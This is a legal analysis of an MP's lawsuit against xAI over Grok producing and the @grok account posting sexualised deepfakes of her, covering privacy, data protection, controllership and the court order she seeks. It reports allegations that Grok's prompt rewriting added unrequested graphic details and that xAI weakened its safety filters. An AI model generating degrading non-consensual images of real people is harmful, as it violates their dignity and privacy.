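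Her accusation that xAI "wants to have it both ways" is only partly fair. A company can both admit that it built a product and deny responsibility for what a customer did with it, without contradiction. The rewriting of requests and the publication of images are harder for xAI to explain, because they happened after the user typed each request. xAI may be right that it did not determine what users typed, but it may still have determined part of what the image model received. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* says that companies may also rewrite requests to filter out illegal content, so the important question is what the rewriting added in Asato's case.

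### Where the two sides disagree

If the admissions are as Asato describes them, much of the dispute is about law. The two sides disagree about whether a picture can breach her privacy if no sensible viewer would believe it is real. xAI could win that argument and still lose under data protection law, which has different tests.

xAI and Asato also disagree about who decided how Grok used her data. xAI says it was the users who wrote the requests, while Asato says it was xAI, which designed Grok and, she says, rewrote those requests and published the results. This dispute may matter more to the order she wants than the argument about fake images, because a court can make a compliance order only if it finds a breach of data protection law. Even if the court found a breach, xAI would dispute that a judge should tell it how Grok must work.

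## Whether an obviously fake image can breach privacy

English judges have held that false information can be private, and that a picture can intrude more than a written description of the same thing. They have not decided whether an image can breach someone's privacy when viewers know it is false. xAI raises this question in its defence, so both sides have to argue from older cases about books, newspapers and real photographs.

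### The two-stage test

The test for misuse of private information comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004). The Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous and printed photographs of her outside a meeting, taken secretly from a parked car. She won by three votes to two. At the first stage of the test, the court decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy "in respect of the disclosed facts", wording that later courts adopted from Lord Nicholls, who was in the minority. At the second stage, the court weighs privacy against freedom of expression, and neither has automatic priority.

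In *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Ltd* (2008), a claim over a street photograph of J. K. Rowling's young son, the Court of Appeal listed the circumstances that usually count at the first stage, including what the claimant was doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, and whether the claimant consented. The lack of consent clearly favours Asato, but it is hard to say what she was doing, or where, in a scene that never took place. Moosavian adds that another circumstance, how the information reached the publisher, suits tabloid newspapers better than deepfakes.

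The Supreme Court confirmed the two stages in Bloomberg v ZXC (2022), a case about a news agency's report of a criminal investigation into a businessman. It also repeated that the effect on the claimant must be reasonably serious, so trivial information isn't protected. That requirement is an obstacle for Asato's claim over the milder pictures, whether or not anyone would believe they were real.

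### Whether a fiction discloses anything

xAI can build its argument on Lord Nicholls's phrase "disclosed facts", since an obvious fiction discloses none. On this view she is really complaining of an insult. English law has no general right against invasions of privacy, and Lord Nicholls gave strip-searches as an example of an invasion that involves no publication of information. He left open how far judge-made law protects people from those. xAI could say that a degrading fake belongs in the same category.

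The argument would probably succeed in a libel claim. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a Sunday newspaper printed the faces of two soap opera actors on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords held that this was not libel because an ordinary reader of the whole article would know that the actors had not posed. Asato would face the same difficulty over any picture that viewers recognised as fake, which may be one reason she did not sue for libel.

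xAI's "reasonable and sensible persons" look very much like libel's ordinary reader. In ZXC, the Supreme Court refused to bring that imaginary reader into privacy law. A judge in a privacy case asks how people would in fact see the claimant after publication, and can take account of a range of reactions, including unreasonable ones. xAI therefore can't win just by describing what a sensible viewer would think. It could still bring evidence that real viewers were not fooled, and it could point out that ZXC concerned an investigation that had really happened.

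xAI's reasoning is also too broad. The @grok account posted its pictures in reply to users' requests, so anyone who saw the exchange knew that software had made them. If that knowledge were enough to defeat a privacy claim, privacy law would not cover even a flawless sexual fake of Asato whenever people saw it below the request. A judge is unlikely to accept that result, so xAI probably needs to show that the pictures are implausible as well as artificial.

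### False stories, fiction and photographs

The Canadian folk musician Loreena McKennitt sued over a book by a former friend, Niema Ash. The trial judge found that nearly all of the book's allegations about a quarrel over money for a house were untrue. Ash had said at trial that the book was true, but on appeal she argued that false statements could not breach confidence. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006), usually called *McKennitt v Ash*. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false".

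That defeats any argument that the images of Asato fall outside the law simply because they are false, but it does not defeat xAI's narrower argument that nobody would think they had a true story behind them. Ash's readers could not tell which parts of her story were untrue, and those parts concerned a real friendship and a real dispute, whereas the pictures of Asato have no true story behind them.

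In the same case, Lord Justice Buxton warned that a court may treat a privacy claim as an abuse of process if the claimant's real complaint is that a statement is false and she is suing in privacy to avoid the rules of libel. The boundary between privacy and defamation has since become less clear. *Privacy, defamation and ZXC v Bloomberg*, a 2022 article in the Journal of Media Law, argues that the Supreme Court moved privacy claims "firmly into defamation's domain" by using them to protect reputation. Asato seems fairly safe from Buxton's objection, because she does not complain that people believed the pictures. According to JURIST, she argues that Grok strips women of their personal autonomy.

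The closest precedent is the High Court's *P & ors v. Quigley* (2008). Mark Quigley had threatened to put a "novella" on the internet in which a married couple, thinly disguised, took part in "unsavoury and fictitious sexual activities". Mr Justice Eady accepted that the activities were imaginary but held that publication would still intrude unacceptably into an intimate part of the couple's lives, and he banned it permanently. His order covered "purported information" about their sexual conduct as well as real information.

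The ruling is very helpful to Asato, but it is a weak precedent. Quigley represented himself and told the judge that he was not particularly concerned about an injunction protecting the couple. He put forward no defence to the privacy claim, so nobody argued the point that xAI is now making. Eady also called the contents "scurrilous allegations", which suggests he thought readers might take the fiction as a hint about the truth, whereas a picture that nobody believes contains no allegation.

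The photograph cases also support her. In *Theakston v MGN* (2002), the High Court let a newspaper report a television presenter's visit to a brothel but stopped it from printing the photographs. In *Douglas v Hello!* (2005), the Court of Appeal explained that a photograph differs from a written report because it makes the viewer a spectator, and sometimes a voyeur. In *Campbell*, Lord Hoffmann thought that a widely published picture of someone in a humiliating situation could infringe privacy even if it was taken in a public place. His remark did not decide the case, because he was in the minority too and the pictures of Campbell were not humiliating.

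All these photographs recorded something real. In Mosley v News Group Newspapers (2008), the newspaper had secretly filmed a man's sexual activities on private property, and the court held that such recording engages the right to private life, according to the New Law Journal's *Mosley v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2008). Nobody spied on Asato, but the point about spectators still applies to her. A person who watches the fake assault sees what looks like Asato being attacked, and can enjoy it as a voyeur while knowing that it is fake.

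Moosavian combines the two lines of cases and argues that if the law protects people from false sexual writing, as in Quigley, and treats pictures as more intrusive than writing, it should also protect them from false sexual pictures. The reasoning is good, but part of it depends on deepfakes being more able to mislead, which doesn't apply when viewers know that an image is fake. It therefore helps Asato more with the realistic images than with the crude ones.

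A bolder argument would not depend on whether anyone believed the image was real. In Reklos v Greece (2009), a case about photographs of a newborn baby, the European Court of Human Rights described a right to control the use of one's own image. If English judges adopted that right in full, using Asato's likeness without consent could be wrong even if nobody was deceived. They have quoted the passage in several cases, as Moosavian notes, but have repeatedly denied that English law contains a separate image right.

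### Three kinds of image

McKennitt suggests first asking whether what an image purports to show would be private if it were real. The assault video passes this test easily, because a genuine recording of a sexual assault would be about as private as information can be. Few viewers would think that someone had really filmed an MP being chloroformed, but the video started from a real interview and looks realistic. Being put on show in this way is harmful whether or not anyone believes the video. Asato should win the first stage on this video, and Quigley gives a judge some authority for that conclusion.

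The bikini pictures are a harder case because they are more believable but show something less private. Lord Hoffmann said that people who go out in public, which would include an MP on a public beach, have to accept that others may photograph them, but that this does not entitle others to publish every picture. xAI could argue that a fake picture of an ordinary beach scene cannot be more private than a real one. Asato answers that she never chose to appear like this and that the users meant to humiliate her. Some of the pictures also exaggerated her breasts, so they appeared to show her body but misrepresented it. Someone who saw a copy outside the original exchange might well believe it was real. She would have a reasonable chance of succeeding over a sexualised picture of this kind, but a poor chance over one that only changed her clothes.

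xAI is most likely to win over a crude image with a visible label saying that AI made it. Pregnancy would normally be private information, but a cartoonish picture of Asato expecting quintuplets tells nobody that she is pregnant, and a judge might also find its effect too slight. A label would help xAI much less with the assault video. It would tell viewers that the attack never happened, but they would still see her being attacked.

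### Politicians, public photographs and satire

Asato's job as a politician weakens her claim less than it would if the images were real. Politicians have to accept closer scrutiny than other people, and in McKennitt the Court of Appeal suggested that they might be among those from whom the public can expect higher standards. That can justify exposing what a politician has really done. Campbell could not claim privacy over her drug addiction because she had publicly denied taking drugs, and the newspaper was entitled to correct the record. A fabricated picture of Asato does not reveal anything she did or correct anything she said.

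Asato's claim concerns the scene that Grok added, not her face or an interview she gave on television, in which she can't claim privacy. It therefore also matters little that the source material was public. In Douglas, a couple who had sold the rights to their wedding photographs could still object to unauthorised pictures of the same event, so a person who agrees to one image keeps some say over others.

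Satire is a more serious answer. Moosavian accepts that the law should leave room for satirical deepfakes, but argues that nobody could credibly call the sexual ones satire, particularly where they mislead people. She may be too confident. In Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting of public figures in sexual positions, with painted naked bodies and heads cut from newspaper photographs. One of those shown, a politician, had persuaded the Austrian courts to ban the painting's exhibition. The European judges held by four votes to three that the ban violated freedom of expression. They treated the painting as caricature, partly because it obviously did not represent reality.

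The assault video has little in common with that painting. It singles out one woman, looks real, and makes no evident point about her politics. The picture of Asato with a hammer and sickle is much closer to political caricature. Users made it within days of her public criticism of Grok, and English courts give political expression strong protection. If xAI does raise free speech, its argument will be strongest for the crude pictures, where the privacy claim is already weakest at the first stage, so a claim over those pictures may well fail on both grounds.

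### The separate data protection question

Under data protection law, the first question is whether the images are personal data, which depends on whether they relate to Asato. She does not need to have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In Nowak (2017), a case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. English courts still generally follow EU rulings from before Brexit. A picture that a user requested because it would look like Asato, and that affected her, seems to relate to her in all three ways, however absurd it is.

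xAI might reply that the woman in a fabricated scene is a fictional character who resembles Asato. Even if a judge accepted that, the original photograph would still be personal data. When Grok took a real picture of her and altered it, somebody processed her data and needed a legal ground for doing so. This is a considerable advantage over the privacy claim, because data protection law covers public photographs as well as private ones.

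Whether the images are inaccurate is less clear. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A believable bikini picture misleads people about what Asato wore and how she looks, but a labelled cartoon probably misleads nobody. xAI's point about obvious fiction is therefore a decent answer to the accuracy complaint, but it does not show that the processing was fair or that xAI had a legal ground for it.

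The special protection for data "concerning" a person's sex life is even harder to invoke. Asato can rely on Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. That ruling came after Brexit, so an English judge may consider it but does not have to follow it. It also dealt with information about people's use of websites and apps, which is very different from an invented scene. A sexual assault is also awkward to describe as part of the victim's sex life. An explicit fake of Asato having consensual sex would fit the words better than the video does, and a bikini picture would hardly fit them at all.

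Asato's data protection claim does not depend on winning the sensitive data argument. If xAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground, people's reasonable expectations count in the balancing test, and they favour her. The controller must also be able to show that it complied with the data protection principles, whereas in the privacy claim Asato must establish her expectation of privacy before xAI has to justify anything. She could therefore lose the privacy claim over a crude picture and still win under data protection law, if xAI was the controller.

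Satire could also help xAI. The 2018 Act exempts journalistic, artistic and literary material from many data protection duties, but only if the controller reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest. The @grok account posted its pictures automatically, so it is hard to see who at xAI could have formed that belief about any particular picture. The company would have to argue that a general belief about the value of the feature was enough.

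Minor harm probably doesn't prevent a claimant from getting compensation. In Farley v Paymaster (2025), more than 400 current and former police officers sued after their pension scheme's administrator posted their annual statements to old addresses. The High Court had struck out most of the claims because those officers could not show that anyone had opened the letters. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that data protection claims do not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A claimant must still prove some damage or distress, and a fear of what might happen counts only if it is well founded. Asato's distress about pictures that people saw is easier to prove than a worry about unopened post, but compensation for the crude images might be very small.

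### What would settle the point

Some of the dispute depends on evidence that a court could examine quickly. The judge would need to see the posts that xAI left online, whether they carry labels, and the replies to them. If copies have spread without the original request, the judge would also want to know whether viewers took them for real photographs. Replies from people who were fooled would badly damage xAI's case, while jokes about an obvious cartoon would support it.

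Lord Hoffmann said in Campbell that the modern claim protects both control over information about one's private life and the "esteem and respect of other people". xAI's argument works only if the law requires a claimant to show interference with the first. A High Court judge could decide that the second is enough when a fake is sexual and degrading, but that ruling would not bind other High Court judges, so only the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court could settle the matter. The judge might also find for xAI on the privacy of the crude pictures but give Asato a remedy under data protection law, which would depend on whether xAI or the user was responsible for what Grok did with her photograph.

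## Whether the user or the developer is responsible for the image

Asato can hold xAI responsible even if the users were also at fault. Data protection law allows several controllers for the same data, so a user and xAI can both be liable for one image. xAI's statement that it "did not determine" what users typed is only a partial answer, because typing is one of several steps in making an image and xAI ran most of the others.

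A court can take each step separately and ask who decided that step's purpose and means, so it doesn't have to choose between the user and the developer. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the case as a choice between the two.

### When several parties share control

In Google Spain (2014), a man complained to the Spanish authorities that Google searches for his name returned old newspaper notices about his debts. Google said it had no control over the newspaper's pages. The EU's Court of Justice still held that Google was a controller, because it decided why and how its search engine processed what it found. Those results also appeared only when a user searched for a name, so xAI needs a better argument than that Grok makes images only when users request them.

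Wirtschaftsakademie (2018) concerned a German training company that had a Facebook page, where Facebook collected data about visitors. The court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because the company's settings influenced what Facebook collected. Nobody disputed that Facebook, which had built the system, was a controller. By the same reasoning, a user who asks Grok for an altered photograph may well be a controller, but that does not release xAI from responsibility. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

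Fashion ID (2019) is the reason to assess responsibility step by step. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. xAI can use this ruling to deny responsibility for the user's request, while Asato can use it to argue that the user's control ended when xAI's system took over.

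These three rulings date from before the end of 2020, so they bind a High Court judge, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. They interpreted an older EU directive, but the UK GDPR defines a controller in almost the same words.

The facts of Russmedia, which the EU court decided in December 2025, are closer to Asato's. On a Romanian marketplace website, an unidentified person posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that the site's operator was a joint controller with the advertiser, partly because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. It also held that the operator should have checked before publication whether the advertisement contained sensitive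 data and whether the advertiser was the woman shown or had her explicit consent. The court treated the information as sensitive even though it was false, which helps Asato's argument under Article 9.

An English judge may consider the Russmedia ruling but does not have to follow it, and might hesitate to make every website check every post in advance. Asato does not need to rely on that part of the ruling. Russmedia lost even though its Romanian site only displayed what an advertiser had supplied. Grok made the picture, so xAI had more control over it than Russmedia had over the advertisement.

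Shared control also affects who pays damages. Under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, each controller involved in the same harmful processing is liable for all the damage, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If the court valued Asato's distress at £30,000, she could recover the whole sum from xAI without having to find the user, and xAI could then pursue the user for a share.

### Training data, training and the system prompt

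No user helped collect Grok's training data, train its models or write its instructions. X may have shared control of the data collection, since it held its users' posts. In 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator took X, not xAI, to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed not to use posts from a period of several months. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained Grok on pictures of Asato.

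American plaintiffs have made more detailed allegations about training. An anonymous woman from South Carolina sued in California on 23 January. Her complaint, Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI and Google filter sexual material out of their training data and that xAI did not do this properly. She says the deepfakes would otherwise "never have been created". That is overstated, because a model that has never seen pornography can still learn what a bikini looks like. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI trains Grok on the sexual images it generates. If xAI did this with the pictures of Asato, it used them for a purpose that no user had chosen.

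xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, so it can hardly deny writing them, but their effect on the images is less certain. In the version that Berger Montague quote, the line about "no restrictions" on adult content applies only if no instruction outside a particular section says otherwise. The name of the file it comes from also suggests instructions for a version of the chatbot, not for the image model. Asato's lawyers would have to show that this line affected requests for pictures.

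xAI could reply that writing a system prompt does not process anybody's photograph. That is correct, and unless xAI trained on her pictures, it may not have processed Asato's data at all before the first request. But the earlier choices settled how Grok would treat her photograph once a request came, and a controller's duties under Article 25 begin when it makes such choices.

### The request and the source photograph

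xAI is right that the user decided to have a picture made of Asato and what to do to her in it, and this probably makes the user a controller too. Data protection law exempts purely personal activities, but the EU court held in Lindqvist (2003) that publishing something online for anyone to see is not purely personal. Even where the exemption covers a user, it does not cover a company that provides the means for those activities.

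xAI could go further and say that it was only a processor, a business that handles data on someone else's behalf and instructions. A company that stores a photographer's files online is usually a processor. This would be a reasonable description of Grok if xAI had no purpose of its own, but there is evidence that it had one. After 8 January, according to Berger Montague's complaint, the @grok account answered some requests for sexualised pictures by inviting users to subscribe, with a link to the purchase page. A subscription cost $8 a month. If that is accurate, xAI was using the demand for altered photographs to sell its product.

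xAI also decided which requests Grok would refuse. Many companies use software that checks a request and blocks it if it is likely to produce a non-consensual deepfake. The plaintiff in California alleges that xAI did not set up such a filter properly for Grok on X. Asato's own allegation, that xAI weakened earlier filters, would be better evidence of control if she can prove it, because it describes a deliberate change.

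The source photograph can reach Grok in different ways. A user can choose a picture and upload it, or tag @grok under somebody else's post, in which case the user still chooses the picture but xAI's system fetches it. If a user only names Asato and Grok looks for a photograph of her online, the system both chooses and fetches the picture, and xAI's position is very close to Google's in Google Spain. The admission Asato reports, that xAI "pulled images from across the internet", would matter if it refers to this kind of search and not to training. The reports also do not show whether the maker of the video uploaded part of her television interview or Grok found it.

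### Prompt rewriting and generation

People usually describe a picture in a few words, but image models tend to work better with long descriptions. Many systems therefore use a language model to expand the request before it reaches the image model. If a user types "put her in a bikini", the language model might add details the user didn't ask for, such as the bikini's size and color, a bedroom and a pose.

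xAI's documentation for developers described this step in 2025. It explained that a chat model revised each prompt before the image model received it, and that the company's software returned the revised text along with the picture. That was an earlier image model, which developers reached directly and not through X, so it does not prove what happened to the requests about Asato. It does make her statement that xAI admits rewriting them easier to believe. What remains unsupported in public is the more damaging part, that the rewriting added "graphic details".

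xAI has a fair answer to some of this. Someone who asks for a sexual picture can expect the system to fill in what the request left out, and no employee chose the details. But a controller does not have to make each decision by hand. Nobody at Google selected the notices about the Spanish man's debts, and the court held Google responsible because it had decided how the search engine worked. In the same way, xAI decided that a language model would rewrite requests and presumably gave it instructions for doing so.

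Grok generated the images on xAI's computers, with a model and settings that xAI had chosen. Grok's users could not download the model and run it at home. When people do that with other image models, the developer may never handle the photograph. Berger Montague also describe a final check that other companies use, in which software examines the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules. If xAI had such a check in January, it either failed to flag the assault video or was set to allow it.

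### Posting by the @grok account

The @grok account could post the finished picture without asking the user to approve it. Asato says xAI admits that it controls the account. The plaintiff in California alleges that the xAI staff mainly responsible for Grok, including its connection to X, work in that state. The City of Baltimore (2026), which sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, alleges that xAI develops Grok and X distributes it to consumers. If Baltimore is right, xAI and X probably shared control of the posting. The ICO is investigating companies from both businesses.

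This stage looks like the best one for Asato, but only for pictures that the account itself posted. Users could also make a picture on Grok's website or app and upload it to X themselves. In that case the user and X controlled the publication, and xAI's responsibility may have ended when Grok generated the picture. Stanciuc reported that people reshared the pictures of Asato and used them to make more, so the posts Asato complained about may include both kinds. She will have to trace each one, starting with the video, because no public report establishes whether the account or a user posted it.

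xAI looks like the sole or joint controller at every stage except the choice of what to request. Asato's weak point is that the facts most useful to her, about rewriting and about who posted the video, have the least public evidence.

### Whether xAI published private information

In the privacy claim, Asato must show that xAI itself used or disclosed her private information, whether or not it was the data controller. xAI's best precedent may be Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), a libel case in which the High Court held that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results. Google's software produced them automatically when somebody typed a search, and nobody at the company chose the words.

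xAI can say the same about Grok, but the comparison is not very close. Google's extracts repeated what other websites had written, and each appeared to the person who searched. Grok made something new, and the @grok account showed it to the public. Automation is also a doubtful excuse in privacy law. In Vidal-Hall v Google (2015), the Court of Appeal let a claim for misuse of private information proceed although Google had gathered the information automatically, through cookies.

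Asato has a harder case over pictures that users uploaded themselves. In Tamiz v Google (2013), the Court of Appeal thought that Google might become a publisher of defamatory blog comments if it left them up after a complaint. That reasoning fits the posts that stayed online after her side reported them, but X ran the network and she is not suing X. To answer that objection, she would have to rely on xAI's own defence, in which the company says it removed some images and left others.

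### Hosting protection

If xAI raised a hosting defence, the wording of the 2002 British rules would count against it. The rules protect a company only for information that a user provided, and only if the company removes it promptly after learning that it is unlawful. Because xAI's system made the picture, it is hard to argue that a user "provided" it.

xAI could say that the user provided everything essential, namely the photograph and the idea, and that Grok merely processed them, much as a video site converts a file into another format. That might be true of a cropped photograph. It is not a plausible description of a video of an assault made from an interview. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU court held that eBay could lose hosting protection by helping sellers to promote their offers, and composing part of the content is more active than that.

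It is unclear whether the protection extends to data protection claims. The 2002 rules exclude questions that data protection law covers, but Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal held in CG v Facebook (2016) that a host could still rely on them. In Russmedia, the EU court held that a host could not. The question matters less to Asato because, even if the protection applies, it would not prevent a judge from ordering xAI to stop.

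### Rulings on other AI systems

Stanciuc was right that no UK court had decided whether a developer is liable for images like these, but the High Court had considered a related question. In Getty Images v Stability AI (2025), the photograph agency Getty complained that Stability's image generator sometimes put Getty's watermark on the pictures it produced. Stability argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed because Stability controlled the training images from which the model had learned the watermarks. She found a small number of trade mark infringements.

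That case did not involve personal data, and it concerned a watermark, which almost no user wants. It therefore helps Asato little with a bikini that a user asked for, but much more with the details in the video that, according to her lawyers, nobody requested.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany held xAI itself responsible for a post by the @grok account. The post said that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received money from taxpayers, but Campact relies on donations. The court issued an interim injunction against repeating the claim because xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through its account. An Amsterdam court also issued an order against xAI in March 2026.

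The Hamburg decision concerned the same account, and its reasoning about publication fits Asato's case well. But the judges decided it in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and under German law. The facts also differ, because Grok got a fact wrong by itself in the Hamburg case, whereas the people who made pictures of Asato intended to produce something false. An English judge could treat the decision as no more than a sensible example.

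The developer won in the American case Walters v OpenAI (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court rejected Walters's libel claim partly because the journalist had not believed the accusation and OpenAI warned users about errors. This reasoning is closer to xAI's argument about obvious fiction than to its argument about prompts, and it would not help xAI on data protection.

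### The American lawsuits over Grok

No American court is reported to have decided who is responsible for a Grok image. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported that the judge in the California class action let the women suing xAI keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. He later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Both rulings were procedural. In New York, a judge declined in July to delay the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude pictures, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

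Even a ruling on liability in the California case might not apply easily to the London one. The California claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and appropriation of likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. A jury could find that Grok was a defective product without considering who controlled anyone's data.

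American companies also have broader protection than British hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over content provided by others, but not over content they helped create. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses Bouck, a case that touches on AI-generated advertising. The court allowed claims to continue on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the decision does not bind other courts.

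On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safety. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the lawsuits as the first by US states over the issue. Virginia's attorney general also alleges that, to push a "lagging product", the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and promoted a mode designed to produce nudity. The state argues that limiting the feature to paying users "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

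If Virginia could prove this, it would help Asato show that xAI had purposes of its own. For now these are allegations, and OPB noted that both complaints rely heavily on investigative journalism, so they may add less new evidence than their number suggests. Virginia also alleges that the companies "declined to implement" the usual safeguards, but Asato says that xAI weakened its filters, so only evidence that it removed existing safeguards would support her directly. A smaller reason for caution is that the complaints say the estimate of three million sexualised images covers eight days, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which made the estimate, gave 11.

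The two states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. New Mexico has since sued Musk personally as well as his companies, and alleges that they ignored warnings from staff (Singh, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). Any such warnings could help Asato if they concerned the image tools and came before January.

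### The records that would decide the point

xAI's own records could settle much of this dispute. For each picture, the court would want the user's exact request, the source photograph and how Grok obtained it, the rewritten prompt, and the account that first posted the result. It would also want the instructions xAI gave to the language model that did the rewriting, and a dated history of the filter settings. The history would show whether xAI weakened a filter, as Asato alleges, or never had an effective one.

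Some of these records may no longer exist, because companies often delete logs after a fixed period. English solicitors have to tell their clients to preserve relevant documents once litigation is in prospect, and a judge may draw conclusions against a party that lets them be destroyed. X may hold other records, such as who posted what. Asato is not suing X, so she would have to apply separately to obtain them.

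If the user who made the assault video never mentioned pulling up Asato's clothes but the rewritten prompt did, xAI's system added that detail before the video model started work. If neither prompt mentioned it, the detail came from the video model, and the court would have to look at how xAI trained the model and what checks it applied to the result. If the user asked for everything in the video, xAI would have strong support for blaming the user. It would still need to explain why its filters let the request through and, if the @grok account posted the video, why it published the result.

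## The order Asato seeks and the court's power to make it

Since she filed her claim, Asato has wanted an order changing how Grok works. A week after the filing, Slaughter and May wrote in *Who answers for AI* (2026) that it understood she was asking for measures to prevent a repeat. In late July, however, PYMNTS's *UK Lawsuit Against xAI Highlights Growing Pressure Over AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) said, citing Reuters, that she had "amended her legal action". Neither the Reuters report that GDN Online carried nor MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI's Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) mentions an amendment, though both refer to court filings.

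English procedure probably explains the confusion. A claimant can start a High Court case with a claim form that describes the claim and the remedy only briefly. The details can come later, in the particulars of claim. Reporters first saw the particulars in late July, so the terms of the order Asato seeks were new to them.

No judge is known to have made the order. Tech Times UK wrote on 28 October that the court had not granted it, and on 20 November Claims Journal still described Asato as seeking it. Neither article mentions an application for an interim order.

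### What the order would require

JURIST gives the fullest account of the terms Asato seeks. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data.

xAI cannot delete every copy of the images because it does not hold them all. It can erase files on its own servers and posts by the @grok account. It would presumably also have to look for images still online, such as the six posts that remained in late July. If a user uploaded a picture to X, X would have to remove it, and neither company can delete a copy on somebody's phone. Article 17 of the UK GDPR provides a right to erasure, but it is not among the articles that JURIST lists. The omission may not matter much, because storing a picture is also processing, and xAI needs a legal ground for it.

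It is less clear which new images the order would cover. The press quotes the phrase about technical measures but paraphrases the rest. GDN Online refers to "manipulated images of her" in one place and to non-consensual sexualised images in another, while JURIST describes an order covering any image of her. If JURIST is right, Asato's own office could not use Grok to make a campaign poster with her face on it. A ban on sexualised images would be much easier to justify, but it would still allow the picture of her with a swastika.

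The ban seems to apply only to future training. None of the reports suggests that Asato wants xAI to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on pictures of her.

The order would protect only Asato. Grok could still make a sexualised image of another MP without putting xAI in breach, although other laws might forbid that. The wider effect would depend partly on how xAI chose to comply. It could block Asato's name and face, which would help only her, or decide it was simpler to refuse sexualised edits of all real people. Other victims could also seek their own orders, and at some point a general safeguard would be easier to maintain than a long list of names.

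Her lawyers told Reuters that the order could have consequences for all AI developers. The judge's reasons would probably matter more to other developers than the order itself. If the court held that Grok's design broke data protection law, people suing other companies could cite the ruling, and so could anyone else whose photograph Grok had altered, though they would still have to bring their own claims.

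### Compliance orders under section 167

Section 167 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows a court to make a compliance order if it is satisfied that someone has infringed the claimant's rights under data protection law. The order must be for the purpose of "securing compliance with the data protection legislation". It can require a controller, or a processor acting for it, to take or refrain from specified steps, and can set a deadline for each step.

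Asato must show that xAI infringed her own rights. xAI could argue that Article 25, which requires a controller to build safeguards into its systems, imposes a general duty and gives no individual a right. She can answer that if Grok processed her photograph unlawfully because xAI had not taken proper precautions, xAI infringed her rights as well as breaching a general duty.

The purpose of the order also limits what a judge can include. Article 25 requires appropriate measures, and a measure can be appropriate without stopping every image. If data protection law would allow some satirical pictures of Asato, a judge could hardly use section 167 to ban them. This may be xAI's best argument against the order as reported, but it supports narrowing the order rather than refusing it.

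Section 167 covers processors as well as controllers, so xAI could not avoid an order by showing that it was only a processor. X may have shared control of the images, but the section's special restriction for joint controllers applies only to processing by the police and other law enforcement bodies. The judge could therefore make an order against xAI alone. X is not a defendant, so the judge could not order it to do anything.

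Most reported applications under section 167 have come from people who wanted copies of their own data. In Ashley v HMRC (2025), for example, the High Court found that the tax authority had not given the businessman Mike Ashley all the data he was entitled to. Making a company hand over documents is very different from making it change a product that millions of people use. Section 167 is worded broadly enough for both, but there seems to be no precedent for an order like Asato's.

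### The general power to grant injunctions

Section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets the High Court grant an injunction whenever it is "just and convenient" to do so. Reports of the particulars mention only section 167, so it is unclear whether Asato also relies on section 37. She may need section 37 if she wins on privacy but loses on data protection, because a judge cannot make a compliance order without a data protection infringement.

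A claimant who wants a final injunction normally has to prove that the defendant has committed or threatens to commit a legal wrong, and that there is a real risk of it happening in future. Section 167 does not mention future risk. In practice this may make little difference, because a judge would see little point in ordering xAI to comply with the law if it already did and was likely to continue.

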